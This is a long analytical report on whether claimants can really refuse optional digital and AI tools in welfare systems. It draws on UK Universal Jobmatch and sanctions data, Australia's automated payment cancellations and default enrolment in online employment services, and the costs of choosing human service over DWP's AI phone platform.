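Nobody could sanction a claimant for refusing DWP access to her account, but refusing made it harder to show that she had obeyed the direction. If she allowed access, she only had to give her email address, and the adviser would look up the rest. Otherwise she had to print the pages, show them on a phone or log in at the jobcentre. The adviser could also see that she had refused, because a search for her account brought up a message that she had not given permission. Staff had a separate code for claimants who had created an account on orders but kept it closed to DWP. It was up to the claimant to prove that she had obeyed, and an adviser who was not completely satisfied had to refer her to a decision maker. If she failed to prove it, she could lose her money.

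By June 2016 the pressure was more explicit. Access was still voluntary under DWP's *Decision Makers Guide Volume 6 Amendment 46* (2016), but advisers were supposed to encourage it. DWP pointed out that access would help to provide evidence of job search. Advisers could also save vacancies to an account they had access to and count this towards the claimant's required weekly activity, so a claimant who refused access gave up both advantages.

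Under the same guide, an adviser could direct a claimant to create a profile only after explaining the site's benefits and meeting a refusal, and did not need to if the claimant seemed likely to sign up anyway. Signing up without a direction therefore counted as voluntary, even though a claimant who refused could expect to be ordered to do it. In an invented example, a man called Dorek claims online on 11 May 2015, and DWP advises him to register with the site. He has not done so by his first interview three days later, and the adviser tells him that he must do it by 28 May.

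Claimants could end up using the site to report to DWP as well as to look for work. *Universal Jobmatch*, a July 2016 factsheet, still distinguished people who used the site voluntarily from those whom DWP had told to use it. It added that DWP might have asked claimants to use the site regularly to report on their job search.

There is less evidence of what staff said to claimants. Disability Lib Dems' *Respect For the Unemployed & Benefit Claimants* (March 2013) alleged that managers in some districts had told advisers to present both the site and access to the account as mandatory. The campaigning page describes no individual cases. It also quotes guidance under which advisers could not even require a profile. This conflicts with the government's announcement three weeks earlier, so the page may have quoted an older version. On access, though, the quoted guidance agrees with the text that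 DWP later released. Some claimants knew the rule. A poster in *Universal Job Match*, a thread on the MoneySavingExpert forum, explained that access was not mandatory but made it easier to prove that you had applied for jobs.

If the allegation about managers is right, some claimants lost a choice because officials misdescribed the rule. The same thing had happened in Reilly, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2013, where a claimant was wrongly told that a voluntary placement was mandatory. A claimant acts on what the official tells her, even when the law gives her a choice, so a statement about choice in a privacy policy does not help her much if her coach has not read it.

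Few people lost money for refusing to use Universal Jobmatch. From June 2013 to June 2015, according to DWP's *Freedom of Information request 2015-3687* (2016), advisers referred 3,520 people for failing to follow a direction to use the site. Decision makers ruled against 2,103 of them and in favour of 589. DWP's *Freedom of Information request 2014-1877* (2014) lists 845 adverse decisions about the site in the last seven months of 2013, about 0.16% of the roughly 529,000 adverse decisions on Jobseeker's Allowance in that period. DWP has no figures for March to May 2013, the first three months of compulsion.

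Such small numbers could mean that most people were happy to use the site, or that most complied to avoid a sanction. Both explanations are probably true of some claimants. Almost two million people had signed up before anyone could order them to, which suggests that many found the site useful. But the figures include only people who disobeyed a direction to use the site, not claimants who stayed off it and then failed to prove their job search in some other way.

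### What the new service will let DWP see

Find a job replaced Universal Jobmatch in May 2018. DWP's March 2026 post *Building a Modern Employment Service* sets out a plan to use its new service to see how claimants meet their commitments, which raises the question of access again.

With Universal Jobmatch, the claimant decided whether an adviser could open her account. The post does not describe a similar choice, mention sanctions, explain whether claimants may stay out of the service, or specify which officials would see the information. It is therefore not evidence that DWP will penalise people who stay out, but it does show that DWP wants the service to hold evidence about commitments. In the example of the AI assistant, a record of that kind changed the choice.

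Whether the tool stays optional will depend largely on how coaches treat an empty record. A claimant who applies through an agency or hands her CV to a shop manager may have nothing recorded in the service, so to her coach she could look the same as someone who had done nothing. She could still bring other proof, but her coach would already have the impression that she hadn't looked for work.

Some claimants will want their coach to see the record. One claimant whom Olejniczak and Harrison interviewed had discovered that an earlier coach had connected a job website to their Universal Credit account. The claimant did not know how the connection worked but asked the next coach to set it up again, and the coach replied that it probably wasn't possible. The government hopes that computers will take over routine work and leave coaches more time for conversation. If a log shortened the checking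 that fills most appointments, both claimants and DWP would benefit.

A digital record can also shorten the path to a sanction. Guy Opperman, then an employment minister, said DWP was automating the referral form for people who miss compulsory appointments, according to Benefits and Work, an advice site for claimants. A coach would still review the form, and a decision maker would still decide whether to impose a sanction. DWP could also automate the form for claimants who have not completed tasks in the new service, though it has not said it will.

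In December 2025 Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, announced more employment support for young people and said that the existing sanction rules would apply if they declined it "without good reasons". He did not say whether a digital assistant would count as support. Until DWP clarifies this, a 20-year-old whose coach offers one cannot know whether refusing it could lead to a sanction.

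### When software cancels the payment

In Britain a person decides whether to impose a sanction. A person did not always decide in Australia, even though the law was supposed to ensure some oversight. Since 2018 Australia has applied its benefit conditions through the Targeted Compliance Framework, which requires job seekers to agree to a plan, search for jobs and attend appointments. Those who repeatedly fail to do so without a reasonable excuse can have their payments suspended, reduced or cancelled. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the framework with Services Australia, a government agency, and employment service providers.

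From April 2022 to July 2024 the system cancelled payments automatically, without the oversight the law required. Parliament had changed the law, but the agencies had not made sure their computers complied with it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) called the cancellations unlawful and warned that their effect on job seekers was likely to be "profound, if not catastrophic".

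The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports 985 of these cancellations, affecting 964 people. A person whose payment stopped lost four weeks' income and had to apply again. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only about 16% of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or serious difficulty with reading. By December 2025, 604 people had received about A$873,000 in compensation, or about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman judged the compensation process unfair, partly because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove what the agencies' mistake had cost them.

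The second investigation also found problems earlier in the process. Services Australia and DEWR overturned many of the decisions providers had made about job seekers. In the framework's "penalty zone", the system automatically suspended people's payments before they could explain. The Ombudsman suggested giving them five days to respond first.

These cases show that a claimant can lose her income through a record and a computer rule even though the written law protects her. None of these job seekers had turned down an optional tool, so their cases are not evidence that anyone lost money for doing that. A British claimant who declines a tool because "a person always makes the decision" is relying on DWP's systems to work as DWP describes them.

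DEWR paused cancellations and reviewed the system. It says it resumed two parts of the framework on 26 October 2026. It can again cancel payments to people who do not meet a requirement to reconnect within four weeks, and suspend payments to people who refuse work. It expects to resume the rest in early 2027. It has published examples of how the resumed process works and trained providers, and in October it began inviting more people to claim compensation.

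### Sanctions in Britain today

DWP imposed 629,249 Universal Credit sanctions on 472,983 people in the year to October 2025, according to *Benefit Sanctions Statistics*, a briefing by a University of Glasgow researcher (Webster, 2026). In the latest quarter, the number of sanctions each month equalled 2.85% of the number of claimants who could be sanctioned, the highest rate since the pandemic. At any one time, 5.86% of these claimants were serving a sanction. DWP takes this count on the second Thursday of each month (*Benefit Sanctions statistics to May 2025*, DWP, 2025).

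In October 2025 DWP recorded 90.1% of these sanctions as penalties for missing an interview or not taking part in one, rather than for anything to do with tools or job searches. If those records are right, only about 3 in 1,000 claimants a month receive a sanction for any other reason, and someone who attends every appointment runs much less risk than the headline rate suggests.

Webster doubts the official reasons for sanctions. The share attributed to missed interviews jumped from 72.7% to 94.8% between September and November 2018, which is hard to explain by a change in claimants' behaviour. He suggests that DWP had introduced new checks on sanctions and that staff switched to recording the reason that was easiest to prove. He calls this only a hypothesis, because DWP has never said exactly when the checks began. If he is right, disputes about job search may cause more sanctions than the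 official figures show.

Some carers and people under 18 lose 40% of the standard allowance instead of all of it. A "low-level" sanction runs until DWP accepts that the claimant has met the requirement they missed, and then for a further fixed period. Public Law Project (2025), a legal charity, worked with a law centre to study 119 sanctions in Birmingham and Coventry. Webster reports that the median sanction in the sample lasted 35 days and cost £524 for a single person over 25, compared with £283 for a court fine. One claimant waited 132 days for DWP to accept that they had complied.

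Claimants who appeal often win. Of 36 concluded cases that had gone beyond DWP's own reconsideration, a tribunal upheld the sanction in only five. This 86% success rate comes from people who had lawyers or advisers, and does not measure how many sanctions are wrong overall. Public Law Project thinks many of them would never have challenged the decision without that help. It also found that winning did not make up for the hardship they had already suffered. DWP publishes no appeal figures for the current form of Universal Credit, so nobody outside the department can check whether the sample is typical.

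DWP argues that sanctions encourage people to take up the help on offer by making clear what they must do in return for their benefit. In its reply about Universal Jobmatch, it added that only a small minority of claimants face one. Nearly half a million people received a sanction within a year. The department's description is fair when that figure is compared with all 8.4 million people on Universal Credit, but less convincing when it is compared with the 2 million or so who could receive a sanction at any one time.

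Supporters can also point out that claimants could ignore a condition that carried no penalty, and that officials sometimes choose not to impose one. According to Webster, DWP researchers interviewed coaches and claimants about a pilot of daily jobcentre visits and found that coaches applied the rules on missed appointments inconsistently and were sometimes reluctant to sanction. Most of those interviewed liked the scheme, which Webster attributes to help that was more closely tailored than in ordinary appointments, though interviews cannot show whether the scheme got anyone into work.

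To learn whether sanctions move people into jobs or damage their health, researchers have to compare sanctioned people with similar people who were not sanctioned. This comparison is difficult because someone who misses appointments may already be ill or have found work, and it requires data that DWP controls. Markson (2022), in *DWP accused of 'culture of secrecy' after blocking access to benefit sanctions*, reported that a University of Glasgow study of sanctions and ill health, including suicide, had stopped after DWP told the researchers to apply for the data again.

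Even if DWP proved that sanctions raise employment, that would not justify sanctioning someone for avoiding a particular tool. DWP would have to show that the tool itself gives people a better chance of finding work than searching without it. Hoban cited the number of employers on Universal Jobmatch, which is a reason to think the site was useful, but he did not compare its users with other jobseekers.

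### What a one-in-twenty risk is worth

Suppose the claimant whose coach recommends the AI assistant is single, over 25 and without savings. She thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance that declining will cost her a month's standard allowance. According to GB News' *DWP hits millions of Universal Credit claimants with deductions*, DWP can deduct at most 15% from payments, or £64 a month for a single person of her age, so the allowance must be about £425. Her expected loss, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, is

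0.05 × £425 ≈ £21

Suppose also that avoiding the assistant is worth £25 a month to her, given the time it takes to use and her unease about the log. If she considers only the expected loss, she should decline to use it, because the £25 she gains is more than the £21 she can expect to lose.

But expected loss treats every pound as equally important. Economists often assume instead that each halving of a person's money hurts as much as the last. If DWP stopped her allowance, she could borrow £85 from her sister and would have to live on a fifth of her usual money that month. On this assumption the risk is as bad for her as a certain loss of x, where

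ln(425 − x) = 0.95 ln(425) + 0.05 ln(85)

This gives an x of about £33, which is more than £25, so she uses the assistant. A man with the same allowance, coach and right to refuse, but with £5,000 in the bank, has the same expected loss. For him, the same method gives the risk a value of only £22, so he declines.

Her one-in-twenty figure is a guess, and probably too high if she attends every appointment. If she believed the chance was 3 in 1,000, she would decline too. But the published reasons for sanctions are too broad to show how often a dispute about a tool leads to one, so she has no better figure. She is more likely to judge the risk by her coach's manner and other claimants' stories.

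The calculation also leaves out much of the harm because it assumes a one-month sanction, ignores the debt to her sister, and counts no consequences beyond the lost money. When asked in the Lords about the effect of sanctions on the children of lone parents, Baroness Sherlock, a DWP minister, cited hardship payments as the government's safeguard, according to UK Parliament. But a claimant must first show that the household cannot meet its most essential needs, and DWP can recover the money later. English councils also cannot use the Crisis and Resilience Fund, which has replaced an older scheme for help with housing costs, to give housing help to someone who needs it because of a sanction.

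One sanction can also lead to another. Olejniczak and Harrison describe a man they call Liam, who has a personality disorder and lost his payment after missing a jobcentre appointment. He then missed a telephone appointment because his phone was broken, and was sanctioned again. His Universal Credit for that month came to just over £50. An adviser told them about a mother who spent the £4 left in her purse on milk and bread for her children instead of the bus fare to the jobcentre, and was sanctioned for missing her appointment.

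## How a default keeps people in a service they could leave

A claimant who does not fear a sanction may still use an optional tool because an authority enrolled her and she never left. A default is what happens to a person who makes no choice, so when the default is enrolment, anyone who does not want the service has to opt out. The alternative is active choice, where the authority asks each person to say yes or no and enrols only those who say yes.

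The British tools described above start only when a claimant opens them, but Australia has tried enrolment by default. In 2020 it began placing job seekers in an online employment service that they could leave at any time. The service was a website and an app, not an AI tool, but it is the closest real case because its users lived on conditional payments and the government counted how many left.

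### Why people stay

Leaving takes effort, since a claimant may have to find the right page, wait on a helpline and explain her decision. Any gain from leaving comes later, if at all. She may also take the default as advice. If a jobcentre signed everyone up for an AI adviser, she could reasonably conclude that it thought the adviser was good for her, or at least that it would rather she stayed. That advice is harder to ignore because the jobcentre can stop her money.

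People also become attached to what they have and tend to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. A claimant who has spent two evenings typing her work history into a system has something to lose by leaving.

A claimant may also stay because she does not know she has a choice. Effort, advice and attachment influence people who are aware of an alternative. If she has never heard that she can leave, making it easier to leave would not help her until somebody told her she could.

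*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ donation experiment that shows how hard it is to infer people's wishes from what they do under a default. When donation was the default, 82% of participants chose to donate, but when it was not, only 42% did. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% chose to donate. Only by comparison with this group can we tell that the donation default left most people roughly where they wanted to be, while the opposite default kept many from donating.

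### How strong defaults are

The main meta-analysis of default experiments, *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, a default moved decisions by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Columbia Business School, where several of the researchers worked, describes this as people choosing the preselected option 27% more. In percentage points, that is roughly the difference between 37% and 63% of people choosing an option.

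The confidence interval describes the uncertainty in the average effect, but the results of individual studies varied much more. Most found that people favoured the default, several found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from it. Defaults had a stronger effect on consumer choices than on environmental ones, and a stronger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the way things already were. People are likely to see a benefits authority's default in both of these ways. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* cites the same meta-analysis for the finding that defaults work about as well in the field as in the laboratory.

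The average is probably too high, though, because journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges (changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open). They estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations and acknowledged some of this publication bias. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data with a stronger correction for the bias and got 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero. They added that some nudges might still work, because the effects varied so much.

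Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared published trials of nudges with all the trials run by two American teams that test nudges for governments. The nudges in the published trials raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, and those in the government trials raised it by 1.4.

These findings weaken the case for defaults less than the case for nudges in general. Mertens and Maier both pooled defaults with reminders, labels and other weaker methods, and the American teams rarely changed a default. In a study of real employees' records that *The Limits of Defaults* cites, 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when it was the default and about 50% when it was not. Only a great deal of bias could explain away a gap that large, but *The Limits of Defaults* also says that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects. A government that makes a tool the default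 can expect many more people to use it than if they had to sign up, but it can't use an average effect to predict how many more.

Defaults may also have more influence on people with less money and education. Kellen Mrkva and colleagues reported in 2021 that a wide range of nudges had stronger effects on people who had lower socioeconomic status, knew less about the subject, or were less comfortable with numbers. These people therefore benefited most from good defaults and were harmed most by bad ones. But the evidence came from consumer and retirement decisions, not from people whose benefits depended on what they did.

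### Australia's Online Employment Services

Online Employment Services began in April 2020, as the pandemic pushed the number of people using employment services from about 635,000 to nearly 1.5 million in seven months. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Online Employment Services Evaluation 2020* (2024), a questionnaire identified the people who seemed most ready for work. They looked for jobs on their own and reported their searches online, usually 20 a month. After 12 months the department normally moved them to a provider, an organisation it pays to help job seekers, largely in person. They could ask to move at any time.

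Staying online was the easiest way to get paid. A new participant had to accept a computer-generated plan within two days or risk having the payment suspended, and from 2021 the payment could not begin until they had accepted the plan. Online participants could accept by clicking a button, while people who went to a provider usually had to attend an interview before being paid. A claimant with no savings therefore had a good reason to accept the online plan before considering a provider.

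Of 107,464 people on income support who started using the service between December 2020 and December 2021, 7,853 (7.3%) later opted out. In a survey of 4,147 participants in early 2022, only 43% knew that they could leave at any time. Most had applied without speaking to anyone, so no official had told them. One participant thought the option might have been among the many things they had to click through, and said it was "super easy to bury important information in unimportant information".

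People could leave through the website or by phone. About three-quarters of those who opted out had contacted a department helpline while they were in the service, but only 47.4% of participants, and 38.2% of those with a disability, knew the helplines existed. Some who knew about them went elsewhere for help, most often because they expected a long wait.

### Who left, and why

The table compares the share of each group that opted out, according to the department's records, with the share that said in the survey that they preferred online services.

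| Group | Opted out after starting | Preferred online services |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 7.3% | 81.5% |
| Aged 50 or over | 15.4% | 72.5% |
| Left school before Year 12 | 14.1% | 72.9% |
| First Nations people | 16.3% | 75.8% |
| People with a disability | 10.4% | 66.3% |

The highest rate, 20.3%, was among people with mixed or poor English. People with criminal convictions (15.9%) and people in outer regional areas (14.4%) also left about twice as often as average. These groups overlap, so the figures don't show which characteristic accounts for the higher rates.

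People who left school early opted out almost twice as often as average, which may seem odd if defaults are more likely to keep poorer and less educated people in a service. But they also had more reason to leave, since fewer of them liked the service. Even allowing for that, the table contains no evidence that the default had a stronger effect on them than on other people. It may have had a stronger effect on people with a disability. They were the least likely to prefer online services, but their opt-out rate was only a little above average, and few of them knew about the helplines that most people used to opt out. The comparison is rough because the survey and the records do not cover exactly the same people.

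The department recorded one reason for each person who left. Just over half preferred face-to-face services, 20.4% did not feel confident with computers or the internet, and 12.2% said the service did not meet their needs. Others found it confusing or too difficult. Only 39 of the 7,853 cited concern about putting personal details online. An AI tool that stores conversations might worry more people than a job-search website did, but the Australian figures suggest that people leave mostly because they want to deal with a person or can't manage the technology. The department has no matching list of reasons from people who wanted to leave but stayed.

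### How many people might have left if they had known

The low awareness makes the 7.3% hard to interpret. If nobody could opt out without knowing about the option, all the people who left came from the 43% who knew. The opt-out rate among those who knew was then

7.3% ÷ 43% ≈ 17%

This assumes that the survey's 43% also holds for the people in the department's records, although the survey came later and included some people who started later. It also assumes that people who knew about the option when surveyed had learned of it in time to use it. The result is sensitive to the awareness figure, and the rate would be about 12% if 60% had known.

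If everyone had known they could opt out, and those who hadn't known would have left at the same 17% rate, about 18,300 people would have opted out instead of 7,853. But that assumption may be wrong, because people who want to leave may be more likely to find out that they can. Someone who hates a website looks for an alternative or rings a helpline and learns about the opt-out, while someone who is happy with it never asks. In that case, the people who didn't know were mostly content, and telling them would have changed little.

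The survey partly supports this objection. Only 35% of the people who had left employment services altogether knew about the option, compared with 43% of all participants, and many of them had presumably found work before they had any reason to look for it. Other answers count against the objection. About 5% of participants wanted face-to-face help and doubted that they could find a job by themselves. They had the most reason to look for the option, but only 29.7% of them knew about it. The evaluators concluded that lack of awareness was the most likely reason they stayed.

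In all, about 18% of participants preferred face-to-face services, close to the 17% in the calculation. The match may be a coincidence, since stating a preference in a survey takes little effort, while moving to a provider means attending appointments. Still, it suggests that 17% is at least a plausible estimate of how many people might have left.

### The earlier trial

Not knowing about the option to leave does not seem to be the main reason people stay in a service. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Online Employment Services Trial Evaluation Report* describes an Australian trial that, from July 2018, randomly selected job-ready people for an online service and sent similar people to providers. In the trial, 72% of participants knew that they could leave the online service, but the published opt-out rate after starting was only 5.5%.

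The two rates are not directly comparable. The trial's 5.5% is a share of everyone selected, including people who never started. As a share of the 17,810 who started, the figure is 6.7%. The trial also lasted only six months, and 6.4% of participants in the later service had left by six months.

| | Trial, 2018–2019 | Full service, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Knew they could leave | 72% | 43% |
| Opted out within six months of starting | 6.7% | 6.4% |
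| Usual time limit | 6 months | 12 months |
| How to leave | By phone | By phone or on the website |
| Aged under 25 | 52% of those selected | 34% of those who started |

Awareness was far higher in the trial, but almost the same share of people left. The method that gave 17% for the full service over its whole length gives about 9% for the trial. Awareness therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the 17% should not be treated as the true demand for leaving.

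The trial does not show that awareness is unimportant, either. Its participants were younger, and young people opted out less often in both services. They had to phone to leave, which takes more effort than using a website. They could also expect to move to a provider within six months anyway, so an unhappy participant might have decided to wait. But the pandemic probably made people in the later service less keen to visit a provider's office.

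Officials explained at the outset that taking part in the trial was voluntary, and 810 people, or 3.8% of those selected, declined before accepting a plan. Among people aged 50 or over, 12% left at that stage, compared with 9.8% who left later. The 6.7% figure excludes everyone who left before starting. It is probably also too low because the evaluators stopped counting while some participants were still in the trial. Three months later, the number who had opted out after starting had risen from 1,191 to 1,488, though some of the extra people may have started after the first count.

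### People who were told to leave

Ignorance is a much weaker explanation for why people stayed after the department advised them to leave. In the full service, 83,027 participants completed an optional assessment with five questions about internet access and everyday online tasks. It flagged 6,090 of them as likely to struggle, and each received a message suggesting that they opt out. Only 1,620 (26.6%) did so, and the other 4,470 stayed in the service.

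Participants received dashboard prompts for further reviews after four and eight months. Fewer than a third of those prompted completed the review. At four months, 22.5% of those who got the strongest advice to leave did so, compared with 14.3% of those who got a milder version and 3.1% of those assessed as needing no action. At eight months, 28.7% of those who got the strongest advice left. People received the stronger message when their answers suggested they were having more trouble, so these differences cannot be attributed to the wording.

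Some people may never have read the advice. A member of the group overseeing the evaluation said that participants ignored many of their notifications. Others may have read it and disagreed, and they may have been right, because five questions can't establish much about how someone will cope. A person who is slow with email may have a daughter who helps, for example. Others may have wanted to leave but put off the call, or disliked the appointments that a provider would require. The records don't show which reason applied to whom. They do show that most people stay in the service even when they are told they can leave and advised to do so, so the alternative of moving flagged people automatically deserves attention.

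Staying did not clearly harm the people who ignored the advice at four months. Between six and twelve months after starting, 51.9% of them left income support, compared with 55.6% of those who had followed the advice. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 290 people had followed the advice, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Whether people wanted to be there

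Most participants seem to have liked the service they were in. In the full service, 81.5% said they preferred online services, and a similar share felt confident that they could find a job by themselves. Many also found the dashboard useful for tracking their requirements, although they often looked for work on commercial sites and used the government's site mainly to report what they had done. Satisfied people have little reason to opt out, so a low opt-out rate does not prove that the default compelled them to stay.

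But a default can also change what people say they prefer. The trial randomly assigned people to online services or to a provider. Afterwards, 72% of those placed online said they would choose online services, compared with 58% of those placed with a provider. Part of this gap arose because the survey counted people who had opted out separately. But even if all of them had preferred a provider, about 65% of everyone selected for the online service would still have preferred online services. Being placed in a service probably made people like it more, or made them less willing to imagine the alternative.

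Keeping people in a service by default isn't necessarily bad. One trial participant was annoyed at first and would probably have left if they had known they could, but then found the service easy and decided to wait for the six months to end. Asking this person to choose at the start would have respected their wishes at the time, but it might have deprived them of something they came to like. The default also had support among people who had gone to providers, 62% of whom agreed that online services should be the first option for job-ready people.

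Employment results were also similar. In the trial, 49.7% of the online group and 51.6% of the comparison group left income support within six months, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evaluation of the full service had no randomly chosen comparison group, so it compared changes in exit rates since before the pandemic between people who were eligible for online services and people who were not. It estimated that the service reduced exits from income support by 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The trial is better evidence because this method works only if the pandemic affected both groups alike.

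The trial's results were less reassuring for people who stayed in the online service for the full six months. After three more months with a provider, 35.7% of them had left income support, compared with 41.0% of similar people who had spent all nine months with a provider. Each group had only about 550 people, and the evaluators advised caution. The result still matters because a default holds these people the longest, and averages that include everyone who found a job in the first few weeks are a poor guide to how they fare.

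For most participants, the default probably did no harm and matched what they would have chosen. On Olsaretti's account, a person who would have stayed anyway stays voluntarily, even if she never heard that she could leave. Someone who wanted help from a person, doubted that she could manage alone and believed that the website was the only option does not stay voluntarily on this account. If the survey is representative, around 3.5% of participants, or about 3,800 of the people who started, fitted this description and did not know they could leave.

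### Whether early exits show that the safeguard worked

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations described the right to opt out as a safeguard for people who could not manage online. Of those who opted out, 69.9% did so within three months and a further 17.3% within the next three. In its evaluation of the full service, the department took this as a sign that the safeguard worked, reasoning that most of the people who should have opted out had done so early.

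The figures don't support that conclusion. They show when people left, but they leave out those who should have left and didn't. A safeguard has to reach those people too. If 100 people needed to leave and only ten managed to, all in the first week, the safeguard would be a complete success by the same reasoning.

Opt-outs were also concentrated early partly because participants kept finding work or leaving for other reasons, so fewer remained to opt out later. Adjusting roughly for this, about 5% opted out in the first three months, and about 2% of those remaining did so in each of the next two quarters. The rate fell sharply, but people then kept opting out at a slow, fairly steady rate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly everyone who needed to leave had already left.

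The evaluators had better but less favourable evidence on the question. Nearly three-quarters of the people the first assessment flagged had stayed, and most of those least suited to the service did not know they could leave. The evaluation says that low awareness could have contributed to the pattern of exits. It also treats the low number of opt-outs as evidence that the department had referred the right people, although a service that concealed the option to leave would also have few opt-outs.

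Nearly 5,500 people left within three months, which shows that the option to leave worked for those who used it. Of those surveyed after moving to a provider, whether by choice or because their time was up, 58.4% found it easy to adapt.

In July 2022, Workforce Australia Online replaced Online Employment Services. The department says it has improved how it tells people about their options, and it has added a digital assistant that answers participants' questions so that they don't have to call the helpline. Most of the people who left the old service had contacted a helpline first, so it matters whether the assistant tells struggling participants that they can leave.

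## What it costs to refuse when the human service is worse

A claimant may know that an AI tool is optional, and trust that nobody will sanction her for refusing it, yet still use it because dealing with a person takes too long. Researchers use the term "administrative burden" for the time, effort, cost and stress of dealing with the state. Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs come from finding out that a service exists and what it requires. Compliance costs are the time and effort that forms, documents and appointments take. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and loss of autonomy, according to an earlier book, *Administrative Burden*.

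### The price of one refusal

Suppose a claimant's landlord raises her rent and she has to report it. An AI assistant would take her through the report in ten minutes, but she would rather deal with a person, so she goes to the jobcentre. A week later an official rings her. The official can't see what she said at the jobcentre, so she explains it all again. The extra help with her rent arrives two weeks later than it would have if she had used the assistant, and her bank charges her £10 for going overdrawn. The figures in the table are invented.

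| | With the assistant | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what to do | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Travel | None | 80 minutes and £6 in fares |
| Waiting | None | 30 minutes |
| Explaining the change | 5 minutes | 20 minutes, then 15 more by phone |
| Late payment | None | £10 bank charge |

Refusing the assistant costs her an extra two and a half hours. If an hour of her time is worth £10, the price of refusing is

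2.5 × £10 + £6 + £10 = £41

That is nearly a tenth of a single person's monthly standard allowance, and she would pay it again whenever something changed. The sum also leaves out the psychological burden, which could be large if she dreads jobcentres or has to justify avoiding the assistant. Someone with a car and some savings would pay less. In *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?*, Moynihan cites research linking poor physical and mental health to more difficulty overcoming burdens.

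The delay, at least, has a real counterpart in Britain. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), a hearing before the MPs who examine government spending, Peter Schofield of DWP said that online applications for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, had cut processing time by an average of 20 days. DWP backdates the money, but claimants can't use it to pay bills that are due while they wait. Some of the 20-day difference may arise because people with simpler cases are more likely to apply online.

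### How the price can rise although no rule has changed

Suppose a jobcentre has 12 advisers and 20 visitors an hour, and each visitor spends an average of half an hour with an adviser. The standard formula for a queue with random arrivals gives an average wait of about 7 minutes. The authority then launches an AI assistant, half the visitors switch to it, and the authority halves the number of advisers. Each adviser has as many visitors as before, but the average wait rises to about 18 minutes because six advisers are more likely than 12 to all be busy at once.

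The visitors who remain are also likely to have harder problems, since software can most easily take over the simple ones. If the average conversation grows from 30 minutes to 35, the six advisers can barely keep up and the formula gives a wait of more than three hours. A real jobcentre sees most claimants by appointment, so they would get a later date or a shorter meeting instead of a three-hour queue.

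Some of the people who preferred an adviser will now give up and use the assistant. The number of visitors falls again, which gives the authority a reason to cut more staff. Its statistics would show the digital service growing more popular every year, and the assistant would still be optional. Eventually the human service would be left mainly to people who can't use the assistant at all.

This outcome depends on a staffing decision. If the authority had kept all 12 advisers after half the visitors left, almost nobody would have had to wait.

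### Jobcentres and phone lines in Britain

British jobcentres have cut the time they give claimants, mainly because they have too few work coaches for their caseloads rather than because claimants moved to software. The National Audit Office found that DWP had 2,100 (10.9%) fewer work coaches than it needed in the first six months of 2024-25. It blamed tight funding and trouble recruiting and keeping staff. DWP had also raised an earnings threshold, which put an estimated 400,000 more people into the group that needs the most support. Between September 2023 and November 2024, 57% of jobcentres reduced their support because caseloads were too high.

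DWP has since made some of these reductions permanent. The first meeting with a coach now lasts 30 minutes instead of 50. After 13 weeks out of work, claimants now see their coach every two weeks. About half used to go weekly. Schofield told the committee that coaches could still give people more time, and described one in Wakefield who had let a meeting run to 40 minutes because the next claimant hadn't arrived. DWP says the changes freed 1,000 advisers to help people with health conditions, most of whom had no support before.

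Trials had supported the move to fortnightly meetings, but no comparable evidence supported shortening the first meeting. According to Credit Connect's *People risk being pushed into poverty by DWP's 'unacceptable' poor service*, the government has acknowledged having no quantitative evidence of the effect, and the committee noted that nobody had asked claimants for feedback. A claimant who wants to discuss why she would rather not use an AI tool now has 20 minutes less to do so.

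The phone lines look better. Universal Credit callers waited an average of 1 minute 37 seconds in October 2025, and PIP callers about 10 minutes. In Hansard's *Departmental Response Times* (2026), a minister told MPs that DWP had answered 43 million calls in 2024-25, up from 37 million, and had cut the average wait by 1 minute 12 seconds. Staff answered 86% of calls, which implies that about 7 million went unanswered. These figures suggest that the human service is not getting worse everywhere, and that phoning is still a reasonable alternative for Universal Credit claimants.

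But averages show little of what happens to a person whom officials send from one place to another. An MP on the committee described a constituent with cancer who tried to report a change in her circumstances. DWP told her to come in person, then to ring, then to ring a different number. She gave up on that last call after at least 38 minutes on hold.

The link between digital uptake and staffing is clearest in child maintenance, another DWP service, where claimants make 82% of their enquiries through an online portal. Helen Wylie, who runs DWP's digital work, said the number of staff the service needs can now fall, or stay the same while demand grows. Schofield expects DWP as a whole to "get smaller". Their plans would make it easier to cut the human service for claimants who refuse AI, though neither of them announced such cuts.

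### Calls that software turns away

DWP already uses AI on its phone lines, where its Conversational Platform handles about a million calls a month. It asks people why they are calling, then directs them to GOV.UK, helps them log in to their online account or passes them to an adviser. It can also answer some questions, such as when the next payment is due and how much it will be.

In its official record of the system, published in December 2025, DWP defines "call deflection" as moving a caller to another channel and calls it "the most effective way to reduce costs". Deflection has risen by 9%, and the share of calls that reach the right team first time has risen by 21%. Schofield's emphasis was different in a letter to MPs, where he wrote that the platform would route callers to "the team best-placed to support them" (quoted in PublicTechnology's *DWP targets use of digital in identifying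 and supporting customer needs*, 2025).

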